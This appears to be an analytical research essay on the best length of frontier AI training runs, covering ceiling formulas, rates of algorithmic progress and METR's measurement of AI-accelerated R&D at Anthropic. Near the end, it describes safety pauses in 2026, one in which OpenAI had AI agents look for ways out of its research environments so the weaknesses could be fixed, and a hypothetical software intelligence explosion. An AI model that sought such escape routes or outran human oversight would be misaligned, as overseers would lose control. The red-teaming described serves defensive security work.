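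In the first row, an update takes 29 seconds, longer than the 20 seconds Meta reports for its job on about 100,000 GPUs. The sequence of updates is therefore not why such a run lasts for months. The 15 days in the second row is optimistic. If utilisation fell with the fourth root or cube root of the number of GPUs, the run would take 27 to 32 days, and it would need the loosely coupled groups described in the previous section to survive failures. Even then, ten times the chips would cut its length to about a fifth.

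A laboratory like OpenAI is limited by how many well-connected chips it is willing to take from experiments and customers. Total supply matters because a larger supply makes that choice easier. OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet OpenAI held back on training compute for GPT-5. Scaling up post-training would have taken more time as well as more compute, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure to release the model ruled it out.

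Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, seem to have chips to spare. SpaceX was renting out GPUs in 2026, and Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell its spare capacity too. A lack of chips is unlikely to be what keeps a run long at such a company. The company may instead be waiting for its researchers to find a training recipe worth using the chips on.

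## How to decide when to start and how long to train

A company that holds its chips back until researchers find a better recipe trades training time now for better training later. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, analyzes the same tradeoff. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, as they assumed, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on current machines should start now, but a longer one would finish sooner if its owner waited to buy a faster machine. For example, a 41-month calculation would finish about three months earlier if its owner waited a year.

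Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *The longest training run* (2022). They asked how much training a developer can fit in before a given date, rather than how soon someone can finish a given amount of work, as the astronomers had. Their answer gives the ceiling on run length.

### The best length for a fixed deadline

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by a date $T$. It chooses a starting date $S$, buys the best chips on sale that day, and trains until $T$ with the best methods known that day. Chips and methods together improve at a steady rate of $g$ a year, so the effective compute by the deadline is

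$$E = C\,e^{gS}\,(T - S)$$

where $C$ depends on the budget. A later start raises the exponential term but leaves less time for training. The slope is

$$\frac{dE}{dS} = C\,e^{gS}\left[g\,(T-S) - 1\right]$$

which is zero when

$$T - S = \frac{1}{g}$$

Waiting one more day makes each remaining day of training slightly more productive but leaves one fewer day to train. The gain outweighs the lost day only if more than $1/g$ years remain, so a developer with less time left should already have started.

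$g$ is the natural logarithm of the yearly progress factor, so threefold progress a year gives $g = 1.10$ and a best length of 0.91 years, or 10.9 months. The ceiling is the time progress takes to multiply the value of a day's training by $e$, or about 2.7. The astronomers' 26 months is the same quantity for an 18-month doubling time.

Money buys more training the later a developer spends it, which Filan called a reverse interest rate in the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Sevilla compared an overlong training run to the sequencing of human DNA, where a project that had been running for years faced a rival that started much later with faster technology.

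### What improves while the developer waits

The length depends on which improvements a developer gains by waiting. Sevilla and colleagues took three rates from earlier studies:

- **Chips:** price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a rate of 0.28.
- **Budgets:** the compute used in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31. Subtracting the 0.28 for better chips leaves 1.03 for rising spending.
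- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.54.

The gains from each improvement multiply, so their growth rates add. With better chips alone, the best run length is 1/0.28, or about 3.6, years. Adding better algorithms cuts this to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets as well cuts it to 6.5 months.

A budget that grows is a reason to wait only if the developer must buy all its chips on the first day. If it can add chips to the run as new money arrives, it loses nothing by starting early, and with chips as the only other improvement the answer returns to 3.6 years. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which algorithms improve too, but the run keeps the methods it started with. Write $g_H$, $g_B$ and $g_A$ for the rates of chips, budgets and algorithms, and $g_C$ for $g_H + g_B$. The best length $L$ then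 solves

$$g_H\left(1 + \frac{g_A}{g_C}\right)L + \frac{g_A\,g_B}{g_C^2}\left(e^{g_C L} - 1\right) = 1$$

Solving the equation by trial and error gives 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 1.2 years for a fixed budget because a growing cluster does most of its work near the end. A developer that starts later loses only the small amount of compute from the early months, and the whole run benefits from newer methods.

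The table repeats the calculation with the rates in Epoch AI's 2025 update, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. In that column, only the 8.6 months comes from the update. The other entries are calculated from the same two rates and, where budgets rise, the 2022 rate for budgets.

| What improves while the developer waits | 2022 rates | 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
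| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months | 9.0 months |
| Chips, budget and algorithms | 6.5 months | 4.9 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |

The 2022 article is confusing to quote. Its summary gives a ceiling of 14 to 15 months, for the case with only chips and algorithms. Its conclusion still mentions a low end of 2.5 months, which seems to predate a June 2023 correction to the 6.5-month case.

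Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their figures to be too high, because progress is uncertain and investors who can't predict it avoid tying up money in long projects. Renting chips also favours starting late and training briefly.

They also answered the objection that few developers work to a fixed deadline. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and in any quarter the model trained with the most compute will come from the laboratory whose run was closest to the best length. Competition would then keep runs under the ceiling even if nobody calculated it. This argument assumes that the laboratories have similar budgets, because a much richer one could train for too long and still use the most compute.

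### When runs would reach the ceiling

Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months has a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mostly because Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress ranges from twofold to sixfold a year. Its range for price-performance is only 1.25-fold to 1.47-fold.

Epoch AI left rising budgets out of the update because developers can add chips midway through a run. The case added in 2026, in which a run keeps its original algorithms, weakens that reason. In that case, a rising budget shortens the best run length even if every new chip joins the run immediately. At the 2025 rates, the ceiling falls from 8.6 months to about 6.6, which is still inside the published interval.

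To estimate when frontier runs would stop getting longer, Epoch AI drew random pairs from its estimates of the trend and the ceiling and calculated when the trend would reach the ceiling in each pair. The median date is May 2027, and the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, a typical frontier run would already last about seven months in October 2026. If run length instead grew 1.4-fold a year from Llama 3.1's 78 days in mid-2024, it would not reach 8.6 months until early 2028.

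If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to that growth, so without them compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

### The cost of a run shorter than the ceiling

The same formula shows how much a developer loses by choosing a different length. A run of length $L$ that ends at the deadline has effective compute proportional to $L\,e^{-gL}$. For the best run, $L = 1/g$, and this comes to $e^{-1}/g$. Dividing one by the other, and writing $x$ for the chosen length as a multiple of the best length, gives

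$$\text{share of the best effective compute} = x\,e^{1-x}$$

With a ceiling of 8.6 months, a three-month run has $x = 0.35$ and a share of 67%.

| Run length | Share of the best effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 47% |

Any run between about five and thirteen months gets at least 90% of the best result, so the wide interval around the ceiling matters less than it may seem. Returns also shrink well before the ceiling. Lengthening a run from six months to 8.6 raises effective compute by only 6%, so a developer would have little reason to keep lengthening its runs until May 2027.

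The three-month run also leaves the chips free for the 5.6 months before it starts. It uses about a third of the chip time of the longest worthwhile run and gets two thirds of the effective compute. The hypothetical 96-day run gets 69%, and could match the longest run by using about 45% more chips.

The loss in quality is even smaller. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which the best models rose by 0.55 points a year. It also compares models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and finds that capability rises by about 0.168 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. At that rate, losing a third of the effective compute would lower capability by about 0.07 points, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier.

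### How fast algorithms improve

Sevilla and colleagues called the rate of algorithmic progress the biggest uncertainty in their model, and it still is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence suggests the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

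Ho and colleagues found progress of about sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. Their result depends heavily on how capability grows with compute, and they had enough data on only three families of models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implied twentyfold a year, a figure they were suspicious of.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, is at the slow end. It estimates that changes to the core learning method, such as the network's design and the rule for adjusting parameters, have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the fast end, and tracks the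 cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

The table puts each of these rates into the formula, with price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year throughout.

| Source of the rate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Ceiling | Share reached by a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3-fold | 21 months | 33% |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 16 months | 43% |
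| Epoch AI's 2025 update | 3-fold | 8.6 months | 67% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 5.7 months | 84% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.7 months | nearly 100% |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a capability that some model already has, which a developer can do by training a small model on the output of a larger one. A developer building the most capable model yet has no larger one to learn from, so its rate is probably far below 60-fold, and a ceiling under three months is unlikely to apply to frontier runs. The slow estimates leave out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is the source of most software progress.

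A more basic problem is that algorithmic progress may depend on compute rather than time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced individual innovations in small models and measured how much more compute training then needed. Together with others from the literature, those innovations accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

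Most of the remaining gain came from improvements that grow with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues trained both transformers, the networks behind today's language models, and the recurrent networks they replaced. The transformers' advantage grew from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers attributed 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and data.

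If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a developer that waits a year with an unchanged budget benefits less than the threefold figure implies, so the ceiling on run length is higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. If compute were the bottleneck, waiting would bring the developer only better chips, and the ceiling would be 3.3 years.

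Alternatively, as the same appendix suggests, researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because compute was growing, and might have found others if it had not. Experiments on small models can't settle this, and the largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters. For a frontier developer whose budget is growing anyway, threefold a year remains a reasonable middle value, but the ceiling could be half or twice as high.

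### The test against 95 training runs

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme that Epoch AI ran with Harvard students, compared the model with real runs. The author began with 746 runs in Epoch AI's data and kept the 95 with enough information. Most of the others were excluded because their length was unknown.

The longest run, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. The post recalculated the 2022 ceilings on run length using a newer estimate of algorithmic progress. The ceiling was 42.6 months when it accounted only for better chips, 10 months with algorithmic progress added, 9.1 months with growing budgets added instead, and 5.4 months with both added. The six-month run exceeded only the 5.4-month ceiling, and this is weak evidence against that ceiling because a developer can train for longer than is best.

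The assumption that developers choose run length to maximise compute per dollar did much worse. On average, the runs used chips that had come out 2.5 years earlier and had about half the price-performance of the best ones available. Among runs that used more than 10²⁰ FLOP, the average chip age was three years. If developers were trading run length against chip quality, the longer runs in any one year should have used worse chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were four runs.

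Longer runs also got more compute per dollar, and the correlation was strong even among the largest runs. The author took this as a sign that developers could have done better by training for longer. That is right, but the penalty formula also predicts this correlation for runs well below the ceiling, where effective compute rises with length. The correlation therefore shows that developers were not aiming for the best length, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is in the right place.

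The author also wrote to AI researchers. Many didn't reply or couldn't disclose anything, but members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said that they and others rarely delay a run for better hardware because large jumps in chip quality are too hard to predict. The author was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribes how developers had chosen run lengths, but found its limits plausible.

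Sevilla replied in a comment that, as far as he understood, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by delaying release. He still expected an upper limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving as fast as they had. The two positions are compatible, because a developer in a hurry to release has a reason to train for less than the best length but not for longer.

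The cost of a late release can go into the same kind of calculation. Suppose a developer starts today and wants its model to be as far ahead of rivals as possible on the day it comes out. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, training for $L$ years adds $0.168 \ln L$ points, while the frontier rises by $0.55\,L$ points in the meantime. The difference is greatest at

$$L = \frac{0.168}{0.55} = 0.31 \text{ years}$$

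or 3.7 months. Using each Llama family's own figure instead of the average gives 2.6 to 4.4 months. This is much closer to the 78 days of Llama 3.1 and the 90 days of Apertus than the 8.6-month ceiling is. The match could be a coincidence, since a model's capability also depends on post-training, but it shows why a developer that cares about its position on release day would stop long before the ceiling.

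### Progress that comes in jumps

The model assumes smooth progress, but new generations of chips arrive every year or two. Most runs are too short to overlap with a release, so delaying the start by a few weeks usually brings no better chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect these jumps to change its conclusions substantially, and Sevilla and colleagues thought the jumps might change the best run length by a few months.

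Suppose a new chip generation arrives every two years and is 1.82 times better per dollar, which matches 1.35-fold improvement a year, while algorithms improve smoothly at threefold a year. Between releases, only the algorithms give a reason to wait, so the best run on current chips lasts 10.9 months. If a new generation is due before the deadline, the developer can also wait for it and train for the time that remains. By the penalty formula, waiting is better if at least about three months would be left.

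The best training length therefore varies between about three and eleven months, depending on where the deadline falls in the chip cycle, and averages about nine and a half. It never exceeds 10.9 months, which is the best length when algorithms improve but chips don't. The calculation assumes that the developer can get enough new chips on release day, which is rarely possible for a large cluster. The best length is also 10.9 months for a developer that already owns its cluster and won't replace it, because better chips on the market don't speed up its run.

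Algorithmic jumps leave the developer with a choice in the middle of a run. Suppose a discovery makes training $m$ times more efficient, the running model can't use it, and the deadline doesn't move. If a share $f$ of the run has passed, starting again gives $m(1-f)$ times the effective compute of continuing, so the developer should restart if

$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{m}$$

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that laboratories often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. In a 90-day run, a 1.2-fold improvement would justify starting again only in the first 15 days, a twofold improvement until day 45, and a tenfold one until day 81. Since most discoveries are small, a developer should usually finish the run and save them for the next one. More discoveries will be made during a long run, however, and their combined gain may eventually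 be large enough to justify restarting.

### Upgrading a run midway

The strongest objection is that developers can change their methods during a run. They save checkpoints anyway, and they can change the software, data or chips before resuming. EleutherAI members told the post's author that OpenAI had changed GPT-4's hardware partway through training, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Some improvements are easy to adopt without starting training over. Software that makes chips work faster without changing the model's arithmetic can be added to a running job at its next restart. Better training text can replace text the model has not yet processed. New post-training methods don't need a new pretraining run. A new network design is harder to adopt because the existing parameters were trained for the old one.

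The model can allow for this by splitting progress in two. Let $g_s$ be the rate of improvements that a run can use only if they exist when it starts, including better chips, and $g_m$ the rate of those it can adopt midway. If each operation counts at the efficiency of the methods in use when the cluster performs it, the effective compute is

$$E = C\,e^{g_s S}\int_S^T e^{g_m u}\,du$$

and the best length becomes

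$$L = \frac{1}{g_m}\ln\left(1 + \frac{g_m}{g_s}\right)$$

If only better chips and the 30% a year of core progress require a fresh start, and a running job can adopt the rest of the threefold improvement, the ceiling rises from 8.6 months to about 13. If the job could adopt every algorithmic improvement, the ceiling would rise to about 17 months. Upgrading can at most double the ceiling, and it makes short runs less attractive. In the 13-month case, a three-month run gets only about half of the best effective compute.

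These figures assume that an upgraded model is as good as one that used the new methods from the start, which may not be true. A new generation of chips often has more memory and different number formats, so a model designed for the old chips won't make full use of the new ones. Early training with poor settings can also leave lasting flaws.

OpenAI compared upgrading a system during training with starting over once the design was final. The system, OpenAI Five, learned to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning, and engineers repeatedly changed its design and settings as it trained. They then trained a second version from scratch with the final design, and it won 98% of its games against the original after 20% as much training.

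The comparison makes the fresh start look better than it was, because the engineers found the recipe by working on the first version. It also comes from a game-playing system whose rules and software kept changing, so it probably overstates the disadvantage of upgrading a language model whose design stays mostly the same. A change of network design is the most likely reason to abandon a language model checkpoint that is otherwise worth keeping.

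## How to recalculate run length for AI-directed research

AI-directed research would change the inputs to the run-length identity and the ceiling formula, but not the formulas themselves. Some inputs can change within weeks, because a developer can copy a better algorithm or faster training code to all its machines as soon as it works. Adding chips, power supplies and buildings takes months or years. The people in charge decide how long safety pauses last.

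### The ceiling at a faster pace

The ceiling is one year divided by the combined growth rate of chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's middle estimates give a rate of 0.30 for chips (1.35-fold a year) and 1.10 for algorithms (threefold). Suppose AI researchers double the pace of algorithmic progress while chips improve as before. A year then brings two threefold improvements in succession, or ninefold in all, and the rate for algorithms rises to 2.20:

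$$\frac{12}{0.30 + 1.10} = 8.6 \text{ months} \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{0.30 + 2.20} = 4.8 \text{ months}$$

For the ceiling to be three months, or a quarter of a year, the combined rate must be 4 per year. Chips contribute 0.30, so algorithms must contribute 3.70, which is 3.4 times their rate today. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, the rate for algorithms would be 12 × ln 2, or 8.32. Adding 0.30 for chips gives 8.62, so the ceiling would be 365/8.62, or 42 days.

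| Pace of algorithmic progress, relative to today | Fall in compute needed, per year | Ceiling | Share of the best effective compute reached by a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 8.6 months | 67% |
| 2 | 9-fold | 4.8 months | 91% |
| 3.4 | 40-fold | 3.0 months | 100% |
| 7.6 (doubling monthly) | 4,096-fold | 42 days | 68% |

Doubling the pace would not make today's runs too long. The hypothetical 96-day run would get 93% of the best effective compute instead of 69%, because the best length would be closer to 96 days. A developer would have to shorten a three-month run only if the pace more than tripled. Faster chip progress would hardly matter by then. If AI researchers also doubled the pace of chip improvement, the 42 days would fall to 41.

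Competition would shorten runs sooner. By the calculation in the previous section, a developer that wants the largest possible lead over its rivals on release day should train for about 3.7 months if the frontier keeps its recent pace. That length is inversely proportional to the pace, so it would fall to 1.8 months if the whole frontier moved twice as fast.

### How much faster research has become

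The most direct measurement covers one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

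Anthropic's own assessments had been lower. It had reported no sustained doubling, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post on METR's findings, reports that Anthropic's estimates went from at least 1.5 in the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

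METR's figure cannot be used directly in the ceiling formula because scores rise with training compute as well as with better algorithms. METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up, so something else must have supplied all the extra speed. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year, like the frontier's, while algorithms improved threefold. In natural logarithms, those yearly rates are 1.61 and 1.10, which add up to 2.71. Progress 1.9 times as fast would be a rate of 5.15. Subtracting the unchanged 1.61 for compute leaves 3.54 for algorithms, which is 3.2 times their old rate.

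| Rise in the pace of capability | Where the figure comes from | Ceiling if algorithms sped up by the same factor | Ceiling if algorithms supplied all the extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's range | 6.9 months | 5.4 months |
| 1.4 | Other laboratories' models included | 6.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.9 | METR's central estimate | 5.0 months | 3.1 months |
| 3 | High end of METR's range | 3.3 months | 1.8 months |

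The last column follows METR's result more closely, and it would put the ceiling at about the length of an ordinary frontier run. It probably overstates the change, though, because some of the extra progress may have come from reinforcement learning (RL) and better data, which a developer can apply to a model it has already started training. Faster progress of this kind still lowers the ceiling, but by a smaller factor. It makes the last months of a run contribute much more than the first, so a developer that starts later loses little and has newer chips and designs for the whole run. If improvements that need a fresh start kept their old pace, and everything else sped up enough to match the 1.9, the previous section's formula for a run upgraded midway would put the ceiling at 7 months instead of 13. A ceiling between three and seven months is therefore plausible for a developer like Anthropic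 in late 2026.

The index could be wrong in either direction. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR suspects that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

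Measures of AI's help to individual engineers give much larger numbers. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* repeats both figures. In September, Anthropic added that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic rated this with its own models. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because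 people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is consistent with this but more limited. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of its studies, includes one on the code of OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. Contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Codex is a product, so this is only weak evidence about training software.

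CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Anthropic's research in October 2026 was therefore AI-assisted rather than AI-directed, and the faster rows of the first table describe conditions that no laboratory is known to have reached.

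The Indian Express also lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. So Anthropic was finishing a run every month or two. We can't infer the length of each run from this, because runs can overlap and some of the three may be further RL on one base model.

### What would shorten a run on the same chips

A better algorithm lowers the minimum run length only if the developer uses it to save time. If an algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given quality to a third, the developer can train an equally good model in a third of the time or a stronger model in the same time. On the same 20,000 chips, a year of threefold progress would shorten the hypothetical run from 96 days to 32 for a model of equal quality, and a year of ninefold progress would shorten it to 11.

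*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares two small models, GPT-2 and nanochat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for seven days on 32 of Google's AI chips. Nanochat, a recent model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight GPUs, at about a six-hundredth of the cost. The post roughly divides the cost reduction into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from the learning method, 2.5-fold from code tuned to the machine, and eightfold from better data.

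Frontier developers have mostly chosen a stronger model over a shorter training run. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, giving up a threefold gain in effective compute to save 64 days of training lowers a model's score by 0.18 points, or four months of progress at the frontier's old pace. If the frontier moved twice as fast, 0.18 points would be only two months of progress, roughly the time saved by the shorter run. Faster progress therefore gives developers a new reason to prefer short runs.

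Better training code raises utilisation, which can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 40% to 60% would shorten the invented run from 96 days to 64, and even perfect code would leave a run of 39 days. Mixture-of-experts models on new chips have the most to gain, since Beam's average was only 18%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that tuning could make a hasty first version of training code 20 times faster, and could still triple its speed many months later. Each new generation of chips or larger cluster lowers utilisation again, so engineers work hard to keep it where it was. AI engineers could do that work sooner after the chips arrive, but they can't repeat the gain every year.

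Automating failure recovery further would save less time, because developers have already automated most of it except tracing silent data corruption. Redesigning restarts for very large clusters would save more. At 100,000 GPUs and Llama 3's failure rate, cutting a restart from ten minutes to two would shorten a run with 87 days of useful training from about 158 days to about 122.

More chips would shorten the run most, but faster research does little to get them sooner. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs in early 2025. Pretraining a model that continued the trend of earlier GPT models would, by his estimate, have taken about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments. Making models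 a hundred times larger every two years would require a company to multiply its chips tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. The largest data centre has doubled in capacity about every seven months, so it would grow by only about 15% in 42 days, the shortest ceiling above.

### Whether experiments limit the speed-up

AI researchers would also want chips to run experiments that show which ideas work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, name this as one of two major obstacles to accelerating software progress on a fixed stock of chips. The other is the months it takes to train each new generation of models. They expect both to slow progress but think plausible workarounds exist, since better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs.

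The disagreement is over how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

If R&D compute stays fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much research labour, because 3.5 to the power of 0.55 is 2. The 3.4-fold pace that brings the ceiling down to three months takes 9 times as much, and monthly doubling takes 40 times as much. These figures don't account for new ideas getting harder to find. By the same formula, the twelvefold productivity reported in the Anthropic polls would have made progress 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR measured. Either the employees overestimated their gains or a shortage of chips held the company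 back more than the formula allows.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers proportionally more chips when they become more productive, and puts AI's share below half once those extra chips are counted. For example, if AI doubled research labour and Anthropic also doubled R&D compute, the pace of progress would double. The extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold, which is 46% of the gain.

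Tadepalli's argument is compatible with METR's finding that the growth of *training* compute did not accelerate, because most R&D compute goes to experiments. But the incentive to buy more chips is not evidence that Anthropic bought them at that rate, and developers cannot always get chips as fast as they want. METR found no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would block further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

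The formula may also overstate how much extra researchers can speed up progress. It assumes they can replace experiments without limit, so it implies that enough of them could reach any pace on the same chips. But if an idea needs a test of some minimum size, extra researchers eventually only lengthen the queue of experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains grow with scale, which suggests that some tests do have to be big.

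Coordination could also limit AI-directed research, even with plenty of chips. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that millions of automated researchers might still be unable to divide and coordinate their work and combine the results fast enough. Two other Epoch AI contributors, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, wrote in late 2025 that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

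A doubling looks attainable on this evidence, whatever its cause, because one company has apparently done it. The dispute over the cause matters more for the faster rows of the table. If AI labour drives the speed-up, the ceiling on run length could fall quite suddenly from five months to two, because a developer can multiply its AI researchers within weeks by running more copies. But those copies also need chips, and if R&D compute drives much of the speed-up, the ceiling will fall no faster than new data centres open.

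More experiments would also take chips from the final run. With half its chips, the hypothetical run would take 192 days. But after a year of ninefold progress, training the same model on those chips would take 21 days. Developers short of chips would therefore either train with less compute or accept a longer run to get a much stronger model.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed training in 2026 because of security and safety concerns. The table leaves out pauses in testing and product releases.

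| Developer | What stopped | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Not published |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | RL in higher-risk training environments | Reported 31 August | Several weeks |
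| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | At least six weeks |

The dates of OpenAI's autumn pause come from the restart date and 11-day length given in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* covers Anthropic's delay, which Dario Amodei described in an essay published on 30 November. He called the delay a precaution, not a response to an incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to the pretraining of a new base model in its October filing for a stock-market listing. The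 two may be the same delay.

A pause in the middle of a run adds its full length to the calendar. An eleven-day pause would lengthen a four-week RL phase like Beam's by 39%, however good the algorithms were. Postponing the start delays the finish by less than the wait, because methods improve in the meantime. If efficiency rises threefold a year, six weeks of waiting make training 1.13 times as efficient, so the hypothetical 96-day run could reach the same quality in 85 days and finish 31 days late instead of 42. If efficiency rises ninefold a year, it would finish 21 days late. Anthropic could therefore recover part of its delay if its researchers kept working on training methods, but it moved some of its people to safety and monitoring instead.

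AI can shorten the security work itself. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments, then fixed the weaknesses they found before restarting training. But people still have to decide whether the fixes are good enough.

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop later ones, though UNN reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. Fourteen days is about a tenth of a 4.8-month run and a third of a 42-day one. If the wait were 90 days, a developer whose algorithms doubled in efficiency every month would wait more than twice as long to use each model as it took to train it.

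## How much retraining would slow AI systems that improve AI

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to new frontier models, and a developer can improve its AI without training one. A better prompt or a more efficient way of running the same model takes effect within hours, while a new network design helps only after a training run of weeks or months. This matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more chips. If every step needed a three-month run, training would limit progress however quickly the AI systems found better methods.

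### Which improvements need a new run

| Improvement | New pretraining run? | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps) | No | Hours |
| Cheaper running: storing parameters with fewer digits, reusing earlier results, sending easy tasks to a smaller model | No | Hours to days |
| Fine-tuning and RL | No | A few hours for DeepSeek-V3, about four weeks for Beam |
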